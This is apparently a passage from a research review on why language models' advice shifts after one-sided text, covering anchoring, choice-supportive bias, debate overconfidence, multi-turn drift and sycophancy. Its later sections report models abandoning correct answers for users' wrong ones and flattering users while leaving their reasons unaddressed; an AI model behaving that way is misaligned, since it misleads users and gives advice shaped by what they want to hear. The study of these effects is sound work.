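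The count probably misses smaller shifts. Cisneros-Velarde took the majority of 50 answers to each question, but ran the models at a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always picks its most probable token, so the 50 answers are mostly identical. If the arguments raised the probability of "YES" from 5% to 45%, the model would still answer "NO" and the table would show no change.

Some of the switches may also have little to do with the arguments. In the example prompt for the paragraph version, the text states the conclusion just before the question. In the chat version, the conversation contains a series of replies, presented as the model's own, that all read "I agree", and the model may simply be continuing that pattern.

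Cisneros-Velarde checked this by replacing the arguments with ones from a different question, a control similar to the street-trees one described earlier. For most models the effect shrank or vanished. Compared with no arguments, Llama 3.3 70B gave ten more "YES" answers with the original arguments, but one fewer with arguments from another question in the same class (another religious question, for example). Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the content of the arguments causes most of the effect.

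That seems right for the larger models, but two of the smaller ones are exceptions. On the direct agree/disagree questions, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B gained as many "I agree" answers from the swapped arguments as from the real ones, though the figures match in every category, so the table may contain a copying error. Even with arguments from a different class, Gemma gained 5 "I agree" answers after a chat, compared with 12 originally. An argument about politics can't be a reason to approve of a church schism, so the run of earlier agreement presumably produced those five. The swap also removes any hint of what the user thinks, so it can't rule out sycophancy.

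### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

Geng and colleagues put the same questions to a model before and after one of four kinds of task. In the debate task, two models from different families discussed either moral dilemmas or requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a set technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. In the reading task, a model summarised a political text, with up to 80,000 words in its context. Half of the texts were conservative and half were progressive. In the research task, the model itself searched the web for material on such a text.

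Geng and colleagues measured the model's stated belief by having it choose between two opposing statements, and its behaviour by having it make a decision. In one dilemma, it played a city official deciding whether a street performance could go ahead without all its permits. For the political topics, it used simulated software tools, for example to approve or deny applicants at a border. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, then judged which side each action supported.

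| Model | Debate | Persuasion (facts) | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not run | not run | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
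| Grok 4 | not run | not run | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The first figure in each cell is the percentage of stated beliefs that shifted, and the second is the percentage for behaviour.

GPT-5 gave up its view in 54.7% of cases after debating, which points against carryover, though it may first look like strong evidence for it. In the debate prompt, each model is told that its opponent holds the opposing view and invited to argue "for why your view is correct", so GPT-5 was defending the view it already held. If arguing for a position mainly entrenched it, GPT-5 should have kept that view.

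This counts against the idea that models come to favour whatever they have just argued. GPT-5's own arguments may still have influenced it, because the context also held an opponent's arguments, which may have had a stronger effect. The persuasion results give mixed evidence on whether arguing back helps a model keep its view. GPT-5 changed its stated view more often under all five persuasion techniques (60.8% to 72.7%) than in debate, but DeepSeek V3.1 showed larger shifts after debate than under any technique.

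The choice of questions also made the debate figures larger. The two models disagreed on each question from the start, and the dilemmas had no obviously correct answer. Some answers to questions like these would change if the model were simply asked again, without a debate. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated beliefs may have shifted less partly because of the safety requests. Geng and colleagues say that it often refused these, and that refusing also helped it convince the other model that a request was harmful.

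The reading results are a better guide to the effect of the text, since the prompt asked only for a summary and no opponent was trying to win. But the percentages of changed beliefs overstate how far reading pulled the models in one direction. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated beliefs after reading, but its net movement was 7.2 points towards conservative answers after conservative texts and only 1.4 points towards progressive answers after progressive ones. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 18.4%, with a net movement of 4.5 points in each case. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Jiayi Geng for general readers, emphasises that the drift follows the direction of the text. That is true of the net movement, which is the part that corresponds to carryover. Averaged over the two directions, however, it is a third or less of the total change for these two models, so most of the changes evidently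 cancelled out.

Conservative texts generally kept shifting the models' stated beliefs further as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while progressive texts shifted them early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive before reading (GPT-5 gave the conservative answer to 21.6% of the questions), so they had less room to move in that direction. Research shifted stated beliefs less than reading did. The research tool tended to collect short excerpts and summaries, so less of the original text ended up in the context.

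The behaviour figures deserve some caution. In Geng and colleagues' border example, a traveller arrives without documents, the model denies entry, and the judging model records this as support for stricter immigration controls, though an official with quite liberal views might have done the same. Still, the behaviour measure detects changes that stated beliefs don't show. After debating, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 40.0% of its decisions but only 24.9% of its stated views, so a model that reports an unchanged opinion may still make different choices.

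Geng and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of a text cause the shift. For each of ten political topics, they ranked the sentences in six of the texts by relevance, using a standard measure of similarity in meaning. They blanked out the top 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences and repeated the test with Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. If the specific information in those sentences caused the shift, removing more of them should have made the shift smaller.

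Blanking out more sentences didn't reliably reduce the shift. Grok 4's shift after conservative reading was 87% with 10 sentences blanked out and 90% with 200. DeepSeek's fell from 17% to 7% on the conservative texts but rose from 10% to 28% on the progressive ones. Geng and colleagues infer that a text's overall framing matters more than its particular points. That may be true, but a text of tens of thousands of words has thousands of sentences, so removing 200 leaves much of the argument in place. With three texts and ten topics on each political side, one changed answer also moves a result by about 3 points. The test gives some evidence that a text's general slant contributes to the shift, but it doesn't rule out that the specific arguments contribute too.

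### Anchoring on known and unknown quantities

*Anchoring* happens when an earlier figure or answer pulls a later judgement towards it. In the classic experiments on people, those who had just seen an arbitrary high number gave higher estimates of an unrelated quantity than those who had seen a low one. Anchoring is a useful simple case because a number contains no argument and the researcher can choose questions that the model can or can't answer.

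Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran an anchoring experiment on gpt-oss-120b as part of PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models. The effect is measured on an index where 0 means that the anchor made no difference and 1 means that the model in effect repeated the anchor as its estimate. People score about 0.49. The model's median was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions in all six versions of the experiment, but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented commodities.

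This fits the prediction that earlier text matters most where the model has no firm view. Bose points out, though, that the behaviour may be sensible, because the number in the prompt is the only information available about a commodity nobody has heard of. The experiment also left out questions on which the model has partial knowledge, such as the mortgage question. A model has a lot of information about mortgages, but that information doesn't determine which loan suits a user whose plans are uncertain.

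The finding of no shift on known facts doesn't hold for every model. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) asked four models 100 factual questions, each preceded by a sentence about a slot machine showing a number. They compared the answers with those given when a row of Xs replaced the number. The models came from the Qwen and Llama families and were all much smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Each model chose from nine possible answers, and in all four the probabilities moved towards the irrelevant number. For the chat version of Qwen, a low number lowered the average answer by 14% of the range of possible answers, and a high number raised it by 20%. For the chat version of Llama, the shifts were 6% and 2%.

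Smaller models have probably learned fewer of the answers, which may explain part of the difference. The method also matters, because measuring probabilities can reveal a shift too small to change the final answer. Owusu and colleagues also cite earlier work by two of them, in which anchors swayed models with low confidence, even when their answers were correct, but not models with high confidence, even when their answers were wrong. An answer may be harder to shift the more strongly the model favours it, whether or not it is correct.

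Owusu and colleagues then traced the effect through the models' internal connections. High and low numbers acted through largely the same pathways, concentrated in earlier layers in Llama and in middle to late layers in Qwen. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) had also located anchoring mainly in early layers. This work has so far covered only single numbers, and six paragraphs of argument could affect a recommendation through different pathways.

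None of these experiments varied both the model's confidence and the side an essay argued. A direct test would measure how consistently a model answers each question in a fresh context, have it write a one-sided essay on each, and check whether its later advice shifts most on the questions it had answered least consistently.

### Experiments that a model recognises

Language models are trained on text that describes famous psychology experiments and their expected results, so Bose ran each experiment both as a routine task and with its name in the prompt. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant says which of several lines matches a reference line after everyone else has given the same wrong answer. When the prompt presented this as an ordinary group task, gpt-oss-120b never followed the majority. When the prompt mentioned Asch, the model followed the majority 83.3% of the time.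 In some of these replies, it identified the correct line but still gave the majority's answer. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either version.

Naming the experiment also made gpt-oss-120b show a framing effect, where its choice between a safe option and a gamble depended on whether the prompt described gains or losses. Anchoring barely changed. Naming an experiment can therefore lead a model to reproduce a textbook result that it wouldn't show in ordinary use, but not for every effect.

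The same worry may apply to the Putin essays, which follow one of the best-known designs in social psychology, but Bose did not test whether a model reacts this way when nobody names the experiment. An everyday request such as the mortgage essay, with no mention of a study and no rating scale, would be much less likely to evoke a textbook experiment.

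## Whether it matters that the model wrote the text itself

One-sided text can shift a model's answers no matter who wrote it, as Cummins and colleagues found with the Putin essays. The best evidence that it also matters whether the model wrote the text itself, an additional influence called the *authorship effect*, comes from an experiment in which the model's earlier reply was only a single letter.

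### Sticking with a first answer

People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call *choice-supportive bias*. In a language model, this means greater confidence in an answer because the model has already given it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, tested for this bias in Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open-weight model. The researchers asked Gemma 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. Gemma got about three quarters of such questions right.

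The researchers then asked Gemma each question again and requested a final answer. In half the conditions, the context still contained its first answer, such as "My answer is b". In the other half, they replaced the letter with "xx". The second prompt also mentioned a fictitious language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, whose answer agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it or was hidden behind "xx". Gemma's only record of its first answer is the context, so hiding that answer makes Gemma start afresh, which researchers can't do with a human participant.

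Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. These figures average over the three kinds of advice, so they partly reflect how Gemma reacted to being contradicted. The condition in which the advice was hidden is closest to the mortgage conversation, because it adds no new information. In that condition, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and the averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones. On a harder set of questions, GPT-4o changed 0.7% of visible answers and 35.2% of hidden ones.

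The change in Gemma's confidence is better evidence of bias than its keeping to its first answer, which is hardly a fault when nothing new has come up. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that Gemma assigned to the two letters, rescaled to match how often it was right. When both the first answer and the advice were hidden, Gemma's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly. When the first answer was visible, but there was still no new information, Gemma was overconfident by 21 percentage points.

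The GPT-4o figures also suggest how arbitrary the favoured answer can be. If a model would answer differently a third of the time, its first answer depends a lot on chance, but showing it that answer makes the model stick to it. Similarly, a model that recommends the fixed rate 55% of the time in a fresh context may then recommend whichever loan it happened to name first with more confidence than is justified.

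Choice-supportive bias can also affect how a model describes its options. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models credit a chosen option with more good features than a rejected one. On a measure where 0 means no difference, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.32, GPT-4o 0.12, Qwen3 0.07 and DeepSeek-R1 0.06. The researchers then trained the models further on examples in which the same feature belonged to a chosen option and to a rejected one. GPT-4o's score fell to 0.01 and GPT-4o-mini's to −0.07, a slight bias toward the rejected option. Training therefore seems able to change this bias.

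### Why the visible answer matters

Gemma might have copied the letter without processing the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, a task on which it makes no mistakes, and replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its real answers only 8.8% of the time, so it was still processing the question. However, it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, which is a lot for such an easy task. The fictitious adviser backed the wrong answer in some trials, which may explain part of this.

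The model might also give more weight to text in the context than to anything it has to recall from training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the context. The bias was about as large as before. Gemma changed 17.2% of visible answers and 33.2% of hidden ones.

In the most important test for authorship, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer had come from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the bias had disappeared. This is stronger evidence against copying than the even-number task, because the same letter was still there to copy and only its stated source had changed.

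An unbiased adviser would give more weight to another model's answer than to its own earlier one, because the other answer is a second opinion and its own tells it nothing new. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer serves as a stand-in for the evidence behind it, so a model that has answered "b" behaves as though it must have had good reason to. That can be sensible for people, who often remember a conclusion after they have forgotten the argument for it. Gemma, however, gave its letter straight away, so there was no earlier argument for the answer to stand in for. The case is less clear for OpenAI's o1-preview, which changed 18.1% of visible answers and 42.6% of hidden ones. It reasons at length before it answers, so its first answer may have summed up reasoning that was no longer in the context.

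Besides naming a different author, however, the new wording said that the other model's accuracy was unknown and invited Gemma to change that model's answer instead of its own. Either difference might make Gemma more likely to switch. A cleaner test would attribute the answer to another model and tell Gemma that the two are equally accurate.

### Stubborn and easily moved

The same experiment found that Gemma gave far too much weight to contradiction. Suppose it has confidence p in answer b, and an adviser with accuracy r says a. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in b should become

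(1 − r)p / [(1 − r)p + r(1 − p)]

With p = 75% and r = 70%, this comes to 56%, a fall of 19 points. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, disagreement lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as it should under Bayes' rule. If that ratio applied to this example, Gemma's confidence would fall to about 27% and it would switch to the adviser's answer. Agreement had close to the correct effect, at 1.1 times the size it should be.

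Gemma changed its answer even when the advice was uninformative. An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-way question is no better than a coin flip, so the formula leaves p unchanged. But when such an adviser contradicted a hidden answer, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

Most of the models were less likely to change their first answer after the adviser disagreed if they could see that answer. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

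| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% |

GPT-4o differed from the other models. It almost never changed a visible answer when left alone, but gave it up five times out of six when the adviser disagreed. A model can therefore stick to an answer until someone objects, then abandon it easily. In the mortgage conversation, a user who simply asks for advice after the essay raises no objection, so nothing would counteract any authorship effect. If the user mentions that a friend prefers the adjustable rate, the model might quickly reverse its recommendation, but the new one would be no better founded than the first.

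### From an answer to an assigned essay

Gemma's answer about a city was its own judgement, whereas an essay for the fixed rate is not, because the user picked the side. If a visible answer matters as a clue to the evidence behind it, a model that takes the request into account should not treat the essay as such a clue. One sentence attributing the answer to another model was enough to remove the bias in Gemma. The request "write me a persuasive case for a fixed rate" could work in a similar way, since it explains why the essay favours that side.

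The essay is in the model's own turn and is written with full confidence. Unless the model added a caveat, its six paragraphs contain no sign that a user assigned the side. The request that did so may be one short line earlier in the conversation. If a model infers its opinions from what it has said before, as people do in Bem's theory, it has to weigh that line against the whole essay and may not discount the essay enough.

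The Putin experiments can't show which account is right. GPT-4o's ratings still followed the essay when Lehr and colleagues ordered it to take a side, but the text alone could have caused that shift. A single-letter answer has no argument or tone, so it can hardly affect a later answer except by being the model's own. This would explain why another model's letter had no effect on Gemma, while an essay supplied by the user did shift GPT-4o. An essay can affect later answers through both its text and its authorship, and authorship could account for anything from none of the effect to a large share of it.

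Kumaran and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, and they say free-form answers still need to be tested. Their method would be easy to adapt to free-form writing. A researcher could have the model write the mortgage essay, tell the model in half the conversations that another model wrote the essay, and then ask which loan to take.

Researchers who insert a ready-made essay in the model's turn, rather than having the model write one, may underestimate the effect. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models as judges of code and of actions taken by AI systems. The models often rated the same output more favourably when it appeared in their own turn. This leniency was strongest for output the model had just produced, and weak or absent for output from other models or people. Judging whether code is correct is a different task from advising on a loan, but the result is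 still a reason to let the model write its own essay.

### Confidence among debaters

Debates are closer to the mortgage essay, because the debaters argue assigned sides. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated six policy motions. Each debater made three speeches and, after each one, privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

| Opponent | After the first speech | After the last speech |
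|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| An identical copy, with the odds stated as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

One side wins each debate, so well-judged estimates should average 50% across the two sides. Prasad and Nguyen add that it is logically impossible for both sides to put their chances above 75%, as they did in 61.7% of the debates between different models. That claim is slightly too strong, because each debater stated its chance before reading its opponent's latest speech. The two had different information, so both could reasonably put their chances above 50% in a particular debate. But this doesn't justify an average estimate of 83%, which is far too high.

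The rise in confidence during the debate is harder to explain by the text alone. After the first speech, a debater's context contained one speech for its own side and none for the other. By the end, it contained three for its own side and two against. Confidence rose even against an identical copy, whose arguments should be about as good, though it should have fallen towards 50% if it simply followed the balance of the text. Debaters evidently gave their own side more weight, possibly because they had written its speeches or because they had been told to win.

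Confidence in winning is also different from belief in the motion. A barrister may grow surer of the verdict during a trial without growing surer that the client is innocent. Prasad and Nguyen did not ask the models what they thought of the motions, and the two measures can differ. In the debates that Geng and colleagues ran, GPT-5 often gave up the view it had just defended. The debaters' overconfidence therefore shows a bias in how models judge the strength of their own case. That bias would affect the mortgage advice only if a model that rates its essay as a winning argument also believes the essay's conclusion.

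Confidence rose much less, from 67.0% to 70.1%, when Prasad and Nguyen told the models to consider explicitly why the opponent could win. A good part of the rise without that instruction thus seems to come from which considerations the model has gone through.

### Arguing against a measured view

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured models' positions before they argued. They put 300 moral dilemmas and other contested questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, asking each question five times and again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a consistent answer. The models then debated both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

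All four models won more often when they argued for the view they had given beforehand. The judge's own views may explain much of this result, though models may also argue better for what they believe. The judge chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of its repeated verdicts, whichever models were arguing, so it probably had firm views. Language models tend to agree about moral dilemmas, particularly easy ones, so a debater arguing for its own view may often have been arguing for the judge's view too.

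A second comparison suggests the opposite. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it. GPT-5 usually found the argument against the model's view clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the opposing case. GPT-5 may have its own biases too, but the comparison gives no sign that models argue less well for a position they would not choose.

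This means a user can get a strong fixed-rate essay from a model that would recommend the adjustable rate. That essay might even contain more evidence than one for the loan the model prefers, and so influence its later advice more. Carro and colleagues did not measure the models' views again after the debates, so whether this happens is unknown. They also describe their measure of belief as relatively weak. A model that gives the same answer five times may have a stable view, or it may just tend to phrase its answers the same way.

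### Early answers that models fail to drop

In the latitude experiment, the facts stayed the same between the two answers, but real users often add facts as they go. Someone might ask about mortgages in general, then mention their income, and later say they expect to move in three years. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models handle this. They split the instructions for 600 tasks, such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. They ran more than 200,000 of these conversations with fifteen models.

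Every model did worse on every task when the instructions came in pieces, by 39% on average. Putting all the pieces into one message as a list restored 95% of the original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. The models could still do the tasks in their better attempts. Their reliability changed most, as the gap between a model's better and worse attempts at the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

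Laban and Hayashi attribute the drop to several behaviors. Models gave full answers before they had the facts, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too heavily on these early answers, which made later ones longer and more muddled. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns of the conversation. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

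One of their follow-up tests comes close to isolating the effect of the earlier conversation. After giving the instructions piece by piece, the simulated user repeated them all in a single final message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model had scored 90.9 when the same list was the whole conversation. The last message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the 14-point gap must come from the earlier messages, which included the model's own premature answers. The gap for GPT-4o-mini was 18 points.

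These figures can't separate the effect of authorship from that of the text itself, because Laban and Hayashi did not present the early attempts as someone else's work. Wrong code might be just as distracting if the user had pasted it in. The tasks also had correct answers, and the early attempts were sincere, if hasty, efforts to find them, whereas a mortgage essay is already finished when the user asks for advice, which is a new task. That difference may matter a great deal, since the performance of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not drop on a translation task in which each turn only added sentences and earlier work needed no revision. A model that treats the advice as a separate task could likewise give it without building on the essay. If it treats the essay as a first draft of its recommendation, it is in the same position as the models that did worse on the other tasks.

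Whether the model treats the advice as a new task depends on how it interprets the user's intent. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models perform worse in multi-turn conversations because they misunderstand what the user wants, not because they lack ability. They report that a method targeting this misunderstanding recovers much of the lost performance.

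Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, similarly treat an assistant's picture of the user as a list of inferences, any of which may be mistaken. After a conversation goes wrong, they estimate which inference most likely ruled out what the user wanted. The assistant then deletes that inference, checks it with the user or keeps it, depending on how suspect it looks. Across four kinds of free-form conversation, this cut the number of extra turns needed to recover by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative they tried. None of their conversations contained persuasive essays, but in the mortgage case the obvious suspect is the inference that the user wants a fixed rate, which the model may have drawn from the request for an essay.

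## Whether the model is telling the user what they seem to want

Carryover could also be sycophancy, with the model treating the request for a fixed-rate essay as a hint about what the user wants to hear. People also ask for one-sided text for a class exercise or a client's brochure, but someone who is choosing a mortgage and asks for only one side probably already leans that way. A sycophantic model might recommend the fixed rate after the request alone, even if it never wrote the essay.

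Chat models may learn this habit in training. AI companies commonly ask people which of two replies is better, train a *reward model* to predict their choices, and train the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, those replies get high scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a test of five reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. On questions that a reward model otherwise got right, it preferred the user's wrong answer in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. However, a request for an essay is a much weaker sign of what the user wants to hear than a suggested answer is, and a chat model doesn't necessarily have every fault of its reward model.

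### When the request is a fair clue

How far the request should move a good adviser follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after the request = odds before × P(request | fixed suits the user) / P(request | adjustable suits the user)

where the odds are those that the fixed rate suits this user better. Suppose that people who are better off with a fixed rate are 1.5 times as likely to ask for the case for one (an invented figure). An adviser who started at 55% should then move to about 65%, and 10 points of the shift would be justified. If the user wants the essay for a client's brochure, the ratio is close to 1 and the advice shouldn't move. The same holds if the user has already described their income, plans and tolerance for risk, since the request then adds little.

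However, the request gives no information about where interest rates are heading, and a user's wish to hear that the fixed rate is best is not a reason to recommend it.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is using a clue about the user properly. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that all 15 models tested adapted their answers more readily to self-described experts than to self-described novices. This may be deference, or it may be appropriate, since a careful assistant should hedge more with a novice and commit more with an expert.

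Reducing sycophancy can also make a model less responsive to good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a reliable outside source does. Instructions that warned only against deferring to the user also made models less responsive to the source, and the drops in responsiveness to the user and to the source were closely correlated (0.87 for frontier models). A model that has learned to give less weight to what its user wants might therefore also give less weight to relevant facts about the user, such as that they lie awake over money.

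### When the user argues

Most tests of sycophancy use people, real or simulated, who state their views outright. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 play the user in five-turn conversations with 13 assistants. The conversations were in Brazilian Portuguese and covered 38 topics, from the death penalty to vaccine safety. On each topic, the user was undecided in one conversation, in favour in another and against in a third. The user pressed the assistant for its opinion in one version of the test and argued without ever asking for it in the other. Another model judged which side the assistant's last reply took.

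Nogueira and colleagues call an assistant sycophantic on a topic if it agreed both with a user who supported the position and with a user who opposed it. The median assistant was sycophantic on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user only argued. The paper describes sycophancy as two to three times higher in debate, but the medians differ by a factor of 1.6. Assistants varied widely. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 34% to 95%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 5% to 8%, so not every assistant gives way to a user who argues.

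The researchers took 300 conversations with ten of the assistants and had every reply judged to see when the assistants changed their verdicts. Only 31.5% of the usable conversations kept the same verdict from the first turn to the fifth. Of those in which the user had taken a side, 44.0% began with a verdict that differed from the user's and ended with one that matched it.

Some of that movement probably isn't sycophancy. Assistants often declined to give an opinion at first, and an assistant that later states the view it would have given anyone will agree with about half of the users who have taken a side. This must have happened fairly often, because undecided users who pressed for an opinion got one by the fourth turn in 96% of conversations. But it can't account for the final replies, which matched the user's side in 71% of conversations when the user asked for an opinion and 78% when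 the user argued. Assistants with fixed views would have matched it in about 50%.

The quality of the user's arguments made surprisingly little difference. When the assistant had stayed neutral with an undecided user, Opus 4.6, playing the user, persuaded it in 84% of conversations, and Sabiazinho-4, a much smaller model, did so in 77%. When the assistant had already taken a side, the figures were 71% and 59%. An assistant that simply told users what they seemed to want would yield equally to good and bad arguments, while one that judged arguments on their merits should yield much more to good ones. The results for neutral assistants were closer to the first pattern, but the mere presence of one-sided text in the conversation could also produce it.

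In all of these conversations the user argued for several turns, but the mortgage user only asks the model to write a one-sided argument and may never say what they think. The 44.0% is therefore evidence that models give way to users who argue, not an estimate of carryover.

*Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) used ready-made arguments. Four models rated their agreement with 62 political statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with or without an argument in the user's message. These are the average ratings when the user sent the statement and the argument together.

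| Model | No argument | Argument against | Argument for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | −1.04 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | −0.53 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | −0.58 | 0.79 |

All four models agreed with a statement more after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it, by 0.50 to 1.43 points. However, Llama 3.2 agreed slightly more after reading arguments against the statements than after reading no arguments.

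Kaur sees a sycophantic tendency in these results. But GPT-4 wrote the arguments, and the prompt introduced each one only as an argument for or against the claim, so little suggested that it was the user's opinion. The text effect explains the shift just as well, as it does for one-sided arguments that don't come from a user. Ratings also shifted when the argument came in a follow-up message after the model had given its view. A model could more easily mistake an argument in that position for pushback from the user.

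### When the model argues against the user

A test is more revealing when the model argues against the user's view. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) gave each of 266 people a topic, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. About a third read a fixed statement against their own view. The others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to start strongly on the opposite side. In half of these debates, GPT-4o also had personal information about the participant.

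GPT-4o moved further than the people did. On a five-point scale, its stance shifted by an average of 1.19 points, or 1.48 when it had personal information, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in the debates shifted by about 0.9 points, hardly more than the 0.75 points for those who only read the statement. In the version without personal information, the average gap between GPT-4o and its opponent fell from 3.5 points to 1.7.

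So after arguing for one side for ten minutes, GPT-4o moved towards the other, much as GPT-5 often gave up the view it had defended in debate. GPT-4o's shift is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, though. The researchers told GPT-4o that it could change its stance in response to compelling points, and some participants presumably made them. GPT-4o also started at the very end of the scale, so any change in its final ratings, even random variation, would have counted as a move towards the participant.

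Jiang and colleagues also classified how participants tried to persuade GPT-4o. Its next reply shifted after 41% of messages containing a logical argument, 40% of those with a personal story and 40% of those with an emotional appeal. A personal story can be good evidence about the person telling it but is usually poor evidence about a policy for everyone. If the model had weighed evidence well, these rates would probably have differed more.

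A model can also hold its assigned position while being sycophantic in its manner. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. The 616 participants included a control group that recorded its views without talking to a model. The researchers told GPT-4o to maintain, if tenable, that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough, or gave it no position. GPT-4o defended both positions, and listeners' opinions moved towards the one they heard. Compared with the control group, the shift on an 11-point scale was 0.96 points for "not far enough" and 0.38 for "too far".

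Even so, a second model coded about 87% of the conversations with an assigned position as sycophantic, compared with 98% of those without one. Frantzi and colleagues applied the label when GPT-4o left the user's opinion effectively unchallenged, either by agreeing or by softening its disagreement with praise and gentle language. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes *substantive* sycophancy, where the model's judgement shifts with the user's, from *social* sycophancy, such as excessive praise, which need not involve any change of judgement. Frantzi and colleagues' label also covers social sycophancy, but only substantive sycophancy matters for carryover, because only it changes which mortgage the model recommends.

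Social sycophancy can still make advice worse. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the stated reasons of 92% of the users who agreed with it, but only about a quarter of those who disagreed. A mortgage adviser that behaved this way would call the user's worry about the cost of fixing sensible, then keep recommending the fixed rate without addressing it. Users also felt they agreed more with GPT-4o in the sycophantic conversations, so a friendly tone is a poor guide to whether a model has changed its position. Frantzi and colleagues measured only the participants' opinions before and after the debate, so their results can't show what GPT-4o would have advised afterwards.

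### Whether reasoning removes sycophancy or hides it

Many models can reason step by step before they answer, which could keep the user's wishes from affecting their answers to factual questions. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested whether it does. They asked six models questions with known answers, then asked again with a remark such as "I think the answer might be" followed by a wrong option. The table shows how often a model switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one.

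| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 8% |

Reasoning made five of the six models less sycophantic, some of them much less, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in twice as often with reasoning as without it. All six models are now old. Sycophancy was also more common on questions without a correct answer, such as everyday moral dilemmas, and choosing a mortgage is more like those questions.

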